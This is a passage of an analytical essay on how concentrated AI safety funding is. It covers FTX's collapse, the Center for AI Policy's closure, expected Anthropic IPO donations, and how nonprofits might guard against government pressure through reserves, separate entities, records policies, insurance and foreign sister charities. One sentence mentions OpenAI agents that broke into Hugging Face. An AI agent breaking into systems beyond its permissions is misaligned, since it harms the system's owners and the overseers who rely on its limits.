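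### FTX and the Center for AI Policy

Two earlier cases give some idea of what happens when money stops. Neither involved government retaliation.

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a charitable fund, the Future Fund, which said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year. AI safety was one of its main causes. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many grants would probably never be paid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised grants.

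Groups that had already received FTX grants could still lose the money, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments it made before it failed. Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small research group, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. In October 2023 the administrators went to court to obtain records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million.

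Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, invited applications from stranded grantees, but it also paused most of its new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it worked out how much money was left for them. An attack on Coefficient would probably make Longview or Astralis more cautious too, as they would face many more applications and might also worry about being attacked next.

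Three years after FTX collapsed, one funder supplied about 70% of the money for AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, thinks effective altruists learned from FTX not to rely too heavily on one funder, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That may be true of individual charities, but it's hard to see in the AI safety figures.

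The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. It had opened in 2023 to lobby Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system for the most powerful models. In two years it held eight briefings and more than 400 meetings with congressional staff.

Its former staff disagree about how much of this was the centre's fault. It hired too quickly, some people did not suit their jobs, and two founding members left early. The staff also blame funders for judging advocacy more harshly than research, partly because a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan. Jason Green-Lowe, the centre's director, complained that AI safety funders published no criteria for judging grants, so he never knew what results they expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the centre, but the other large funders did not step in.

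The case shows that several separate funders can refuse the same grant, especially if their staff have similar backgrounds, though they may have been right to refuse this one. It also suggests that advocacy groups, which are the most likely to annoy officials, would suffer most from the loss of a funder because they have the fewest alternatives. A former employee of the centre estimated very roughly that 2% or 3% of AI safety money goes to lobbying groups, and many foundations and donor-advised funds will not give to a 501(c)(4) at all.

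### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could change all these figures. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes where the donations would come from.

| Source | Value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
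| Company match for staff pledges | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Tied to the staff's gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Mostly late 2027 or after, if the founders keep their word |

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Without them, expected gifts totaled about $156 billion on 19 November, the first day of trading, and $144 billion at the close on 23 November. In two more trading days, a falling share price reduced them by $12 billion, more than six times what the whole AI safety field expects to receive this year.

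Nobody has reserved this money for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts as one possible use of the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic says none of the fund's Anthropic shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, so the fund would do little for groups like the Center for AI Policy. Donors may prefer global health or animal welfare. In September, before the listing, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, suggested that AI wealth might add around $40 billion a year to American giving for all causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). His estimate assumed that OpenAI would also list its shares and that donors would spend 10% of their assets each year.

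Even a small part of the $144 billion would greatly change the field. If 1% of it went to AI safety groups in a single year, they would receive $1.44 billion on top of the 2026 total.

| | 2026 estimate | With $1.44 billion of Anthropic money | If Coefficient also directed half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.85 billion | $3.29 billion | $3.29 billion |
| Coefficient's share | 54% | 30% | 52% |
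| Share that is new Anthropic money | None | 44% | 44% |

In the middle column, the field depends much less on Coefficient, but 44% of its money now depends on the value of Anthropic. If Anthropic's shares halved in value before the donors sold them, the field would lose $720 million. A hostile government could cause such a fall by cancelling the company's contracts or investigating it, without acting against any charity.

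The outcome in the last column could come about because donors need advice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but rely on very few advisers to find and vet projects. New donors who hire the same advisers would add money but few independent decisions. According to Pollard, Berger said at a public discussion in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

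Some effective altruists worry more about independence than about the share price. AI safety groups test Anthropic's models, criticise its policies and sometimes call for laws that would cost it money. If most of a group's income comes from people who got rich from Anthropic, the group may go easy on the company without being asked. Donors who work there will tend to prefer research that fits its view of AI, and groups that want to halt AI development will grow more slowly. Relatedly, Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

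There are good replies to the concern that AI safety funders are too closely tied to AI companies. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, who don't all agree with one another or with management. Cash that a charity has already received no longer depends on the donor or the company. Some funders have also taken precautions. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. Coefficient now by default gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, and Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their staff.

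These precautions guard against donors' personal profit motives better than against shared opinions. A donor who gives away every share may still think Anthropic is the most responsible AI company and choose which groups to fund based on that opinion. One test would be whether, over the next few years, groups that call for binding limits on Anthropic grow as fast as the rest of the field.

### The case for one large funder

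A large specialist funder can act faster than a committee of small ones. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in total to 114 organisations in its main round.

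Funders also need scale to build expertise. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff who work on AI safety grants at the funders Manifund lists. Having more funders does not guarantee better decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's chief executive admitted that its 2026 round, its first with two main donors, caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some of its own evaluators. Berger argues that research groups such as Redwood Research, which helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, would not exist without philanthropy. For years, few other funders were willing to risk funding such groups.

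A large funder can also afford a legal fight. Media Matters' legal fees of about $15 million would equal three years of spending by the hypothetical group above, but they are less than 1% of the $2 billion Coefficient expects to give to all causes this year. If the government attacked a single research group, a rich funder could pay the group's lawyers and staff until a judge ruled.

The funder would have to be willing, though. The big sponsors of donor-advised funds did not stand by the Southern Poverty Law Center, although they could easily have afforded to. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a Coefficient post, acknowledges that Good Ventures "is not well-positioned to support" some organisations. A large funder under scrutiny might well rule out more.

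Concentrated funding therefore helps most when the government attacks a grantee, but it does the most harm when the funder is the target. If Coefficient had to stop its AI grants tomorrow, the other funders would need to more than double their expected giving to replace that money, and they would have fewer than half of the field's grant staff to decide where it goes.

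## Ways to protect organisations and funders, and what each costs

Most protective measures work mainly against one kind of pressure, and some create a new weakness. A group that opens a sister charity abroad, for example, becomes harder to shut down but easier to accuse of foreign influence. None of them can stop an official from starting an inquiry. At best, they let a group last longer and keep more of its work going during one.

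### Reserves and multi-year grants

Reserves help against almost every kind of pressure, because most kinds cut income or add bills. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) had large reserves when prosecutors indicted it in April 2026. Nonprofit Law Blog's *DAFs and Southern Poverty Law Center* puts its endowment at over $738 million, nearly all of which it may legally spend. The SPLC could therefore absorb the loss when three sponsors of donor-advised funds stopped grants to it after the indictment. Those sponsors had supplied about 7% of its 2025 contributions, according to ProPublica's *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (2026).

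A small group that spends $5 million a year and saves $500,000 annually needs five years to build six months' reserves. A funder can speed this up by paying for several years in advance. The hypothetical group described earlier has a $5 million budget, $2.5 million in reserves and one funder that provides 60% of its income. Suppose that funder promises $9 million over three years, but officials block its payments after the first year.

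| How the funder pays | Grant money left after year one | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| In yearly instalments | None | 10 months |
| All three years in advance | $6 million | 34 months |

A three-year promise paid in instalments is therefore worth no more than a one-year grant if the funder is the target.

Paying in advance makes it hard for the funder to withdraw from a project that goes badly, and it leaves money idle while other groups go without. Idle money matters a great deal to donors who think dangerous AI may be only a few years away. Grantees also can't use reserves in a frozen account, and if a donor goes bankrupt, its administrators may reclaim them, as FTX's grantees learned.

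Grants help most if they are unrestricted, because a group can't spend a grant for interpretability research on a lawyer. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Legal Defense Funds Protect Nonprofits Under Political Attack by Trump Administration* (2025), Natalie Roetzel Ossenfort of Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, urged funders to give general support and let grantees decide how to use it. A foundation may give such support even to a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. A foreign funder that gives money without assigning tasks also makes it harder for the Justice Department to call the recipient a foreign agent.

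### More funders, and different ones

A wider mix of funders protects a group when one of them comes under attack, and it also helps with public opinion. Participants in the survey experiment on charities under crackdowns preferred charities with many small supporters. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, welcomes individual gifts of any size because they would show broader support, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

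Small gifts also have an advantage in a tax dispute, because donors can deduct them whatever the outcome. While a charity challenges a revocation in court, each individual donor can still deduct up to $1,000. According to ICNL, larger gifts made during the case are deductible only if the charity wins.

Diversifying funding takes a lot of work. To replace a $3 million grant with gifts of $500, a group needs 6,000 donors every year, and a technical research team may never find that many. Six foundations giving $500,000 each would be more realistic, but each has its own forms, deadlines and preferences. A new funder also adds little protection if its money comes from the same fortune as the old one's. Public grants add another source of money, but officials can cancel them.

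### Separate entities for research and lobbying

A group that does research and lobbying can split into a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation. This mainly reduces the risk that the charity loses its tax-exempt status for excess lobbying. It can also limit the damage from a scandal or lawsuit, because a claim against one entity does not automatically reach the other's money. Each entity needs its own board minutes, financial records and bank account, and the advocacy organisation has to pay the charity a fair price for any staff time or office space it uses.

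The group has to do this early. A charity that has already lost its exemption for lobbying cannot turn itself into a 501(c)(4).

Separating two organisations on paper achieves little if the same three people run both from one email system, because a subpoena to either will turn up the other's business. Mixing their money is also dangerous. Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit primer* (2025), a guide to asset freezes, explains that if the government cannot easily separate money tied to a crime from the rest, it can take all of it. NSPM-7 also directs officials to look for "networks", and they may see one in a cluster of organisations that share staff. For a team of six that meets Senate aides twice a year, the extra accounts and tax returns probably cost more than the split is worth.

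### Giving through donor-advised funds or companies

Some donors avoid private foundations because foundations face strict rules, public tax returns and severe penalties if the IRS ends their status. A donor-advised fund avoids most of these burdens and can keep the donor's name from the public. By 2024 sponsors of these funds held more than $327 billion, and about a quarter of individual giving in the United States passes through them, according to ProPublica.

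The drawback is that the sponsor owns the money and can refuse any grant. ProPublica found that sponsors use this power unevenly. Vanguard Charitable pauses grants to any organisation that faces formal charges, while Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360 only reserve the right to stop grants when the government is investigating. Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360 both cut off the SPLC but kept paying Providence, a Catholic hospital system, after Washington State's attorney general sued it over its billing of poor patients. DAFgiving360 also kept paying a white nationalist foundation that was under investigation in New York. ProPublica found no sign that the sponsors chose by political viewpoint. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fidelity and Schwab Ban Gifts From Donor-Advised Funds to NRA-Affiliated Charities* describes an earlier case, in which Fidelity and Schwab, whose charitable arm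 is now DAFgiving360, stopped gifts to charities affiliated with the National Rifle Association because of reported tax investigations.

Vanguard's rule is predictable, but it lets a prosecutor stop grants to a charity by getting it indicted. A discretionary rule may spare the charity, but donors can't predict how it will be applied. Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, told the reporters that sponsors would probably do best to follow the IRS's list of eligible charities. An AI safety donor can look for a sponsor that promises in writing to do so, or split the money between two sponsors. One former Fidelity executive, angry about the SPLC decision, plans to move her balance elsewhere.

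Donors can also give through an ordinary company, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did when they set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. Such a company has no exemption for the IRS to revoke, files no public list of grants and can fund charities, lobbying groups and businesses. But its owners pay normal taxes. If $100 million of investments yields $5 million in a year, a foundation owes 1.39% of that income, or $69,500, while wealthy owners of a company could owe 23.8%, or $1.19 million. The owners also get no deduction until the company gives money to a charity. Officials can still subpoena the company or pressure the owners' other businesses.

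In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Civil Society Isn't Prepared for Trump's Attacks* (2025), Yelena Litvinov and Tatyana Margolin, who support activists in repressive countries, suggest that a nonprofit register a limited-liability company in another state or country and leave it dormant. If the government halted the nonprofit's operations, donors could pay the company, which would hire the staff as consultants. Litvinov and Margolin also mention prepaid cards and cryptocurrency.

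Their advice draws on countries such as Russia and Uganda, where a group may have no court to turn to, so it needs care in the United States. If a company suddenly takes over a charity's payroll during an investigation, it could look like an attempt to hide money, and paying in cryptocurrency would make that suspicion worse. They also expected the Senate to pass the bill on "terrorist supporting" groups, but it never did. Opening an account at a second bank, as they recommend, costs almost nothing and is hard to object to.

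### Compliance reviews and record-keeping

Careful compliance with the law removes legitimate grounds for a decision against an organisation, which makes a decision based on a pretext harder to defend. Joshua Mintz, general counsel of the MacArthur Foundation, advises foundations to have lawyers review their operations confidentially and fix small errors before an auditor finds them (Mintz (2026), in *Inside Job*). Covington's *Practical Advice for Nonprofits and Donors After the Presidential Memorandum* (2025) adds routine checks, such as whether a group has registered to raise money in every state that requires it, and suggests telling staff what to do if agents come to their homes.

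Record-keeping is harder because two pieces of good advice conflict. A group that keeps fewer files has less to search and hand over. The policy group in the earlier example faced a $400,000 bill to review 60,000 emails. If a routine deletion policy had left only 20,000, the bill would have been about $133,000 at the same rate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Data Subpoenas and Online Harassment Are Silencing Many Nonprofits* advises groups to gather only essential data and delete it as soon as possible.

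But a group may need old files to defend itself. A group that claims a FARA exemption has to prove it qualifies, and the government has five years to bring charges. ICNL therefore tells groups to document the facts that support their claim. The best evidence might be a three-year-old email in which the group proposed a project before any foreign funder had heard of it.

A written retention schedule can reconcile the two. It might keep grant agreements, board minutes and project proposals for seven years but delete ordinary email after one year. The group has to adopt the schedule before trouble starts and stop deleting records as soon as an investigation seems likely. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison.

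Mintz also wants foundations to examine their grantees more closely, especially for protest activity and foreign ties. This protects the foundation but gives small grantees more work, and a nervous programme officer may use it as a reason to refuse a grant. Mintz suggests that foundations also pay for their grantees' lawyers and accountants. But compliance did not save Memorial in Russia, and it does not stop an official from singling out a critic.

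### Legal defence funds and insurance

Free legal help for nonprofits has become scarcer as their need for it has grown. Of the 33 nonprofits that responded to Reuters in 2025, 27 feared that Trump's pressure on law firms would threaten their access to lawyers, and at least a dozen groups said firms had already backed away, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. New funds and networks have filled part of the gap. The Meyer Foundation set aside $1 million a year through 2027 for needs including litigation. The Council on Foundations helps community foundations and other grantmakers pay for audits, investigations and threatened lawsuits. The MacArthur Foundation's *Pro Bono Counsel Landscape* (2026) lists a network that offers free or low-cost help with congressional inquiries.

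These sums would pay for a good first response but not for a long fight. Media Matters spent about $15 million in 20 months, as much as the Meyer Foundation's fund would provide in 15 years. Many of the new projects are also tied to a particular cause. The Nonprofit Legal Defense Network, for instance, grew out of the dispute over diversity programmes (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Funders Step In to Help Nonprofits Facing Legal Threats Over DEI*, 2026). An AI safety group that works with Republicans might hesitate to take help from organisations known for suing the Trump administration.

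The field could set up its own fund. If 50 groups each paid in $40,000, the $2 million would cover five document reviews like the one above. The fund would run out quickly if officials targeted many groups at once, and its records would give officials a list of members.

Insurance spreads the cost more widely. Directors and officers policies usually pay for lawyers when someone brings a claim against a charity's leaders, though whether a request for documents counts as a claim depends on the policy's wording. Rosanes (2026) warned in a trade magazine article, *When nonprofit funding falls short, governance risk is next*, that scrutiny by state attorneys general was exposing nonprofit boards to claims they did not anticipate. Most of these policies cover only claims made while they are in force, so a group has to buy one before anyone brings a claim. The Midas Project tried to get insurance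 after OpenAI subpoenaed it, and could not.

### Joint commitments among funders

In April 2025, MacArthur and 20 other grantmakers and philanthropy groups declared themselves "united behind our First Amendment right to give", in a statement quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *70-Plus Foundations Meet the Moment and Pledge to Increase Their Grants*. Three foundation presidents organised the campaign, called Unite in Advance, after watching the government take on law firms and universities one at a time. By September, 723 organisations had signed, according to ImpactAlpha's *Foundation leaders ‘unite in advance’ of expected attacks on spending and speaking*.

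After the killing of Charlie Kirk, Trump and Vice President JD Vance vowed to dismantle liberal networks and their funders. In a second statement, on 17 September 2025, more than 100 foundations condemned political violence and defended their freedom to give (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *100-Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack* (2025)). Within a week the number had passed 150 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facing Free Speech Threats, Foundations Prepare for Next Volley* (2025)).

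It is hard to tell whether the statements deterred anyone. Trump signed NSPM-7 eight days after the second one. Mintz wrote in May 2026 that the IRS had not yet taken the action foundations feared, but court rulings, caution inside the IRS or a lack of staff could explain that equally well. Under pressure, McKnight raised its grant budget and MacArthur added $60 million to its planned 2025 payout, while ImpactAlpha reported that other foundations paused funding and removed references to diversity from their websites.

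A contract could oblige foundations to pay each other's grantees, which signing a letter does not. Four funders could agree to cover half of a fifth funder's grants to shared grantees for six months if officials stopped it from paying. The hypothetical group above, which gets $3 million a year from its main funder, would then receive $750,000, or three more months of runway. This would work if the blocked funder were medium-sized, but not if it were Coefficient Giving, which expects to provide more AI safety money in 2026 than all the other funders combined. The contract might also lead to accusations that the funders were acting as one network.

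### Broader political support

Public support matters most when the decision is up to Congress, because legislators who vote on a foundation tax or a foreign-agent bill have to face voters. The Council on Foundations is trying to build that support with its "Generosity Builds" campaign. The council's chief executive, Kathleen Enright, thinks people don't notice how much they rely on nonprofits (Pollard, 2026, *America’s nonprofits and foundations launch huge PR campaign*). In a 2023 survey, only about one adult in 20 said anyone in their immediate family had used a nonprofit's services in the past year, although many hospitals and churches are nonprofits.

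AI safety groups have fewer beneficiaries to point to, but many people share their worries. Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders alongside them. On the right, Humans First Action campaigns for an "America First" approach to AI and has held town hall meetings in ten cities. Its existence would make it harder for an official to portray concern about AI as a left-wing plot.

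Allies also bring their own enemies and aims. A coalition with opponents of data centres would add millions of sympathisers, but it would draw a research group into the dispute over Chinese influence, in which members of Congress have already asked for investigations. Support also takes years to build, so it does not help a group that has just received a subpoena.

### An American group with a British sister charity

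Founding a sister charity abroad is the most ambitious of these measures, and the one whose benefits conflict most directly with its risks. Suppose the American group with the $5 million budget helps found a charity in London with the same mission. The British charity has ten researchers and its own trustees, donors and bank account. The American group sends it a grant each year.

| What happens in the United States | What the British sister protects | What it doesn't protect, or makes worse |
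|---|---|---|
| The IRS revokes the group's exemption | British charitable status, staff and Gift Aid | American donors can't simply deduct gifts to London instead |
| The Justice Department opens a FARA inquiry | Nothing | The sister is a foreign principal, so it creates the exposure |
| The group receives a subpoena | Files that only the British charity controls | Every email the two have exchanged |
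| Officials freeze the group's account | Salaries and research in London | American salaries, and possibly London too after a terrorism designation |

Revocation is the easiest of the four to survive. The IRS has no say over an English charity's status, so the London team can carry on. The American group survives too, because the IRS cannot shut it down or take control of its assets, as ICNL points out. But its donors lose the tax deduction, and American individuals generally can't get one by giving directly to a foreign charity instead. American foundations can still fund a foreign charity if they supervise the grant.

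In a FARA inquiry, the risk comes from the British sister charity. The American group might become its agent if it briefed a senator or raised money in the United States at the British director's request. Even writing a memo on Congress for the London office could make it an agent, since ICNL reads the definition of "political consultant" to include informing a foreign principal about US policy. When the two charities plan American work, they should therefore make the decisions in the United States, record that they did so, and avoid phrases such as "on behalf of our London office".

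A criminal case would be unlikely. The recent prosecutions that Cohen, Petersen and Burbage describe in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* involved alleged work for the interests or officials of foreign governments. Britain's register of foreign influence, which opened in 2025, covers work directed by foreign governments, so a grant from a private American charity would not trigger it.

The FARA risk grows just when the British sister charity would be most useful. While money flows from America to Britain, the American group can easily show that nobody in London controls it. If its main American funder then stops giving, the group has $167,000 a month left from other donors. The British charity could send $100,000 a month, which would be 37% of the group's income. That share would rise to 54% if the other donors became nervous and halved their gifts. Foreign money alone still wouldn't make the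 group an agent, but the group would have lost its best evidence of independence. A lobbyist acting at its request could also need to register, because a foreign principal might now be financing the group "in major part".

An independent sister charity in Britain gives an American group partial protection against a subpoena. The American group has to hand over whatever it controls, even if it is stored abroad. It usually can't hand over files that belong to the British charity, and a House committee has no power over British trustees in London. This protection disappears if the two organisations share an email system or a director. A prosecutor may also be able to get the British charity's emails by serving a warrant on an American technology company that stores them.

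The effect of an account freeze depends on its legal ground. An ordinary freeze under a warrant covers the accounts it names, so the London charity can keep paying its own staff. Protect Democracy suggests that organisations with some work entirely abroad consider setting up that part of the organisation abroad. A terrorism designation reaches much further, because American people and companies everywhere must then block the designated group's property. The London charity could not lawfully send money to its designated sister through an American bank. If the London charity had American trustees or held dollars, its own bank might close its account out of caution.

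Moving money to London after an investigation had begun would also be dangerous. In 2006, the Treasury froze about $1 million belonging to the charity KindHearts without warning, explaining that KindHearts might otherwise have moved the money. A federal court later ruled that the government should have obtained a warrant first. KindHearts settled in 2012, paid its debts, gave the remaining money to other charities and closed.

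If the second charity costs an extra $150,000 a year for auditors, lawyers and administrators, that comes to $750,000 over five years. Had the American group saved that money instead, it could keep operating for three more months after losing its main funder. The London charity is therefore worth the money if the researchers want to work there anyway, but not if it exists mainly as a refuge, because it protects only people in London and most of the staff live in Boston. George Soros's foundations moved their own staff safely from Budapest to Berlin, but the Hungarian groups they funded stayed exposed to retaliation.

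### Donor anonymity and the charge of hidden influence

Donors can have good reasons to want privacy, as the NAACP's members did in the 1950s. An AI safety donor might work for a company that dislikes the group they fund, or own a company that needs a government contract. Giving through a donor-advised fund, a company or a 501(c)(4) can keep such gifts out of the newspapers. Since 2020, 501(c)(4)s have not had to tell the IRS their donors' names.

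Anonymity protects donors much better from journalists and colleagues than from the government, since a sponsor or bank that knows a donor's name must disclose it if it receives a valid subpoena. Anonymity also supports the accusation that secret money controls the debate. Neville Roy Singham's use of a donor-advised fund was one of the House committee's main reasons for pursuing the groups he funded. A group with anonymous donors has trouble answering a false rumour that it takes Chinese money, because it can't prove who its donors are without naming them.

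Openness about funding lets anyone check grants, as they can in Coefficient Giving's public database, but critics have used such information to describe the field as one donor's creation. The survey experiment on government crackdowns nevertheless suggests that openness helps with public opinion.

A disclosure threshold would avoid most of the conflict between transparency and donor privacy. If the hypothetical group named every donor who gave more than 5% of its income, it would name three of its six funders and account for 85% of its money. A nurse who gave $200 would stay anonymous. The rule would be hardest on someone who wanted to give a large sum and had a real reason to stay anonymous. The group would have to decide whether to accept that money despite the suspicion an unnamed large donor would raise.

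### Speaking less, cooperating or resisting

The easiest protection is silence. A group can stop criticising officials, take provocative pages off its website and do only technical work. Hume (2026), in *Nonprofit Toolkit*, published by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, warns nonprofits against taking themselves "off the field" before anyone threatens them. On this view, attacks that begin with outspoken or weak groups usually spread to others, so silence can at most delay an attack. Keith Thirion of Alliance for Justice likewise warned in *Nonprofit Quarterly* against "complying out of fear with laws that don't even exist".

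Mintz is more cautious, although MacArthur helped lead the joint statements. He tells foundations to obey the law as it stands and not to be "anticipatorily obedient". But he also thinks a foundation might reasonably drop grants outside its core mission, where even a few could bring trouble, and keep needlessly provocative language out of documents that investigators might obtain. That seems sensible for an AI safety funder, provided its staff know which subjects are core, because otherwise they will each quietly avoid different subjects.

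Cooperation can work. After activists complained to the IRS about a Gates Foundation scholarship for racial minorities, the complaint seems to have gone nowhere, partly because the foundation had already opened the programme to all races. Mintz notes that the episode still frightened others in the field. An AI safety group could make a similar concession over a minor programme without losing much, but if officials objected to its support for binding safety laws, conceding would mean abandoning its purpose.

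Members of the Effective Altruism Forum have debated whether their movement should oppose democratic backsliding in the United States. Those in favour argue that AI safety advocacy needs a free society, and that AI companies' owners could enlist a less democratic government against their critics. *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events* suggests that the movement's silence is partly a "collective illusion", in which many people are worried but each assumes that the others are not. Another possible explanation in the post is that people are tired of the subject.

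A commenter on *Is American democracy at risk?* opposed taking sides in the 2024 election, mainly because it would have made effective altruists' organisations less effective once Trump won and they had to work with his administration. The commenter also doubted that effective altruists could have changed the result, given that they failed to get SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, into law, and said that some of them preferred Trump anyway.

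That last argument became weaker in September 2026, when the administration cast effective altruism as an enemy even though the movement's main organisations had not campaigned against the president. Staying out of party politics did not win the movement goodwill, but it may have delayed the attack, and an AI policy group that had endorsed Kamala Harris would probably get fewer meetings with Republican senators today. Groups can also resist without being partisan, for example by suing over an unlawful subpoena.

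A second forum debate is about where donors should send their money. *Stop donating to AI safety research* urges individuals to give to 501(c)(4) groups instead of research charities. According to the post, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. The post argues that research only helps if companies use it, and that laws can make them use it. It adds that most foundations can't or won't fund much lobbying, so individuals have to fund it.

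A donor with $5 million of income who planned to give $1 million to a charity could instead give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same after-tax cost, according to the post.

One commenter objected that the distinction between research and advocacy is more useful than tax status, since charities may also do advocacy and most of those that do are short of money too. Another pointed out that Coefficient funded more policy work in 2025 than the post counted, although the author replied that those grants went to charities. The lobbying comparison is lopsided because it compares one group with a whole industry.

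Shifting donations from research charities to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups offers mixed protection. Revoking a 501(c)(4)'s tax-exempt status would not raise the after-tax cost of giving to it, because those gifts were never deductible. These groups can also defend the field in Congress, which research charities can do only within limits. But they are the most visible targets, and few foundations will replace their donors if they leave. If donors moved all their money out of research, the field would become more vocal and easier to attack.

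### The view that the risk is too small

Some people think most of this preparation is a waste. No AI safety nonprofit is publicly known to have faced a government subpoena or audit, and officials threaten far more often than they act. In April 2025, ICNL told nonprofits to distinguish "risk versus noise", because many politicians' claims about tax status had no legal authority. Gettysburg Connection's 2026 article *America’s nonprofit sector is pushing back against an ‘authoritarian playbook’* also found that the White House and Congress had followed up on few of their threats, though it noted the SPLC's indictment. By ProPublica's count, members of Congress have opened over 135 investigations into nonprofits since 2025, and the country has well over a million nonprofits.

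That base rate understates the risk to a group the president has more or less described, but the objection is right that protection must be worth its cost. A simple test is to divide a measure's yearly cost by the loss it would prevent, which gives the yearly chance of an attack at which the measure pays for itself. The figures here are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss prevented in an attack | Break-even chance per year |
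|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance and records review | $10,000 | $250,000 | 4% |
| British sister charity, as a refuge only | $150,000 | $1 million | 15% |
| Emergency plan at a very large funder | $500,000 | $100 million | 0.5% |

On these numbers, someone who put the risk at 2% a year would advise a small group to skip the sister charity and even the review, but would still advise the large funder to prepare. The funder's plan passes the test easily because so many groups depend on the funder. The case for small groups to prepare is stronger than the test suggests, because it ignores that a $250,000 loss might close some groups, while others would survive it. A group that might close should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

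A group that waits for clearer evidence before protecting itself may lose some of its options. After a subpoena arrives, it can still raise emergency money or hire a lawyer, but it is too late to buy insurance for that claim, or to start deleting old emails or set up a sister charity without looking as though it has something to hide.
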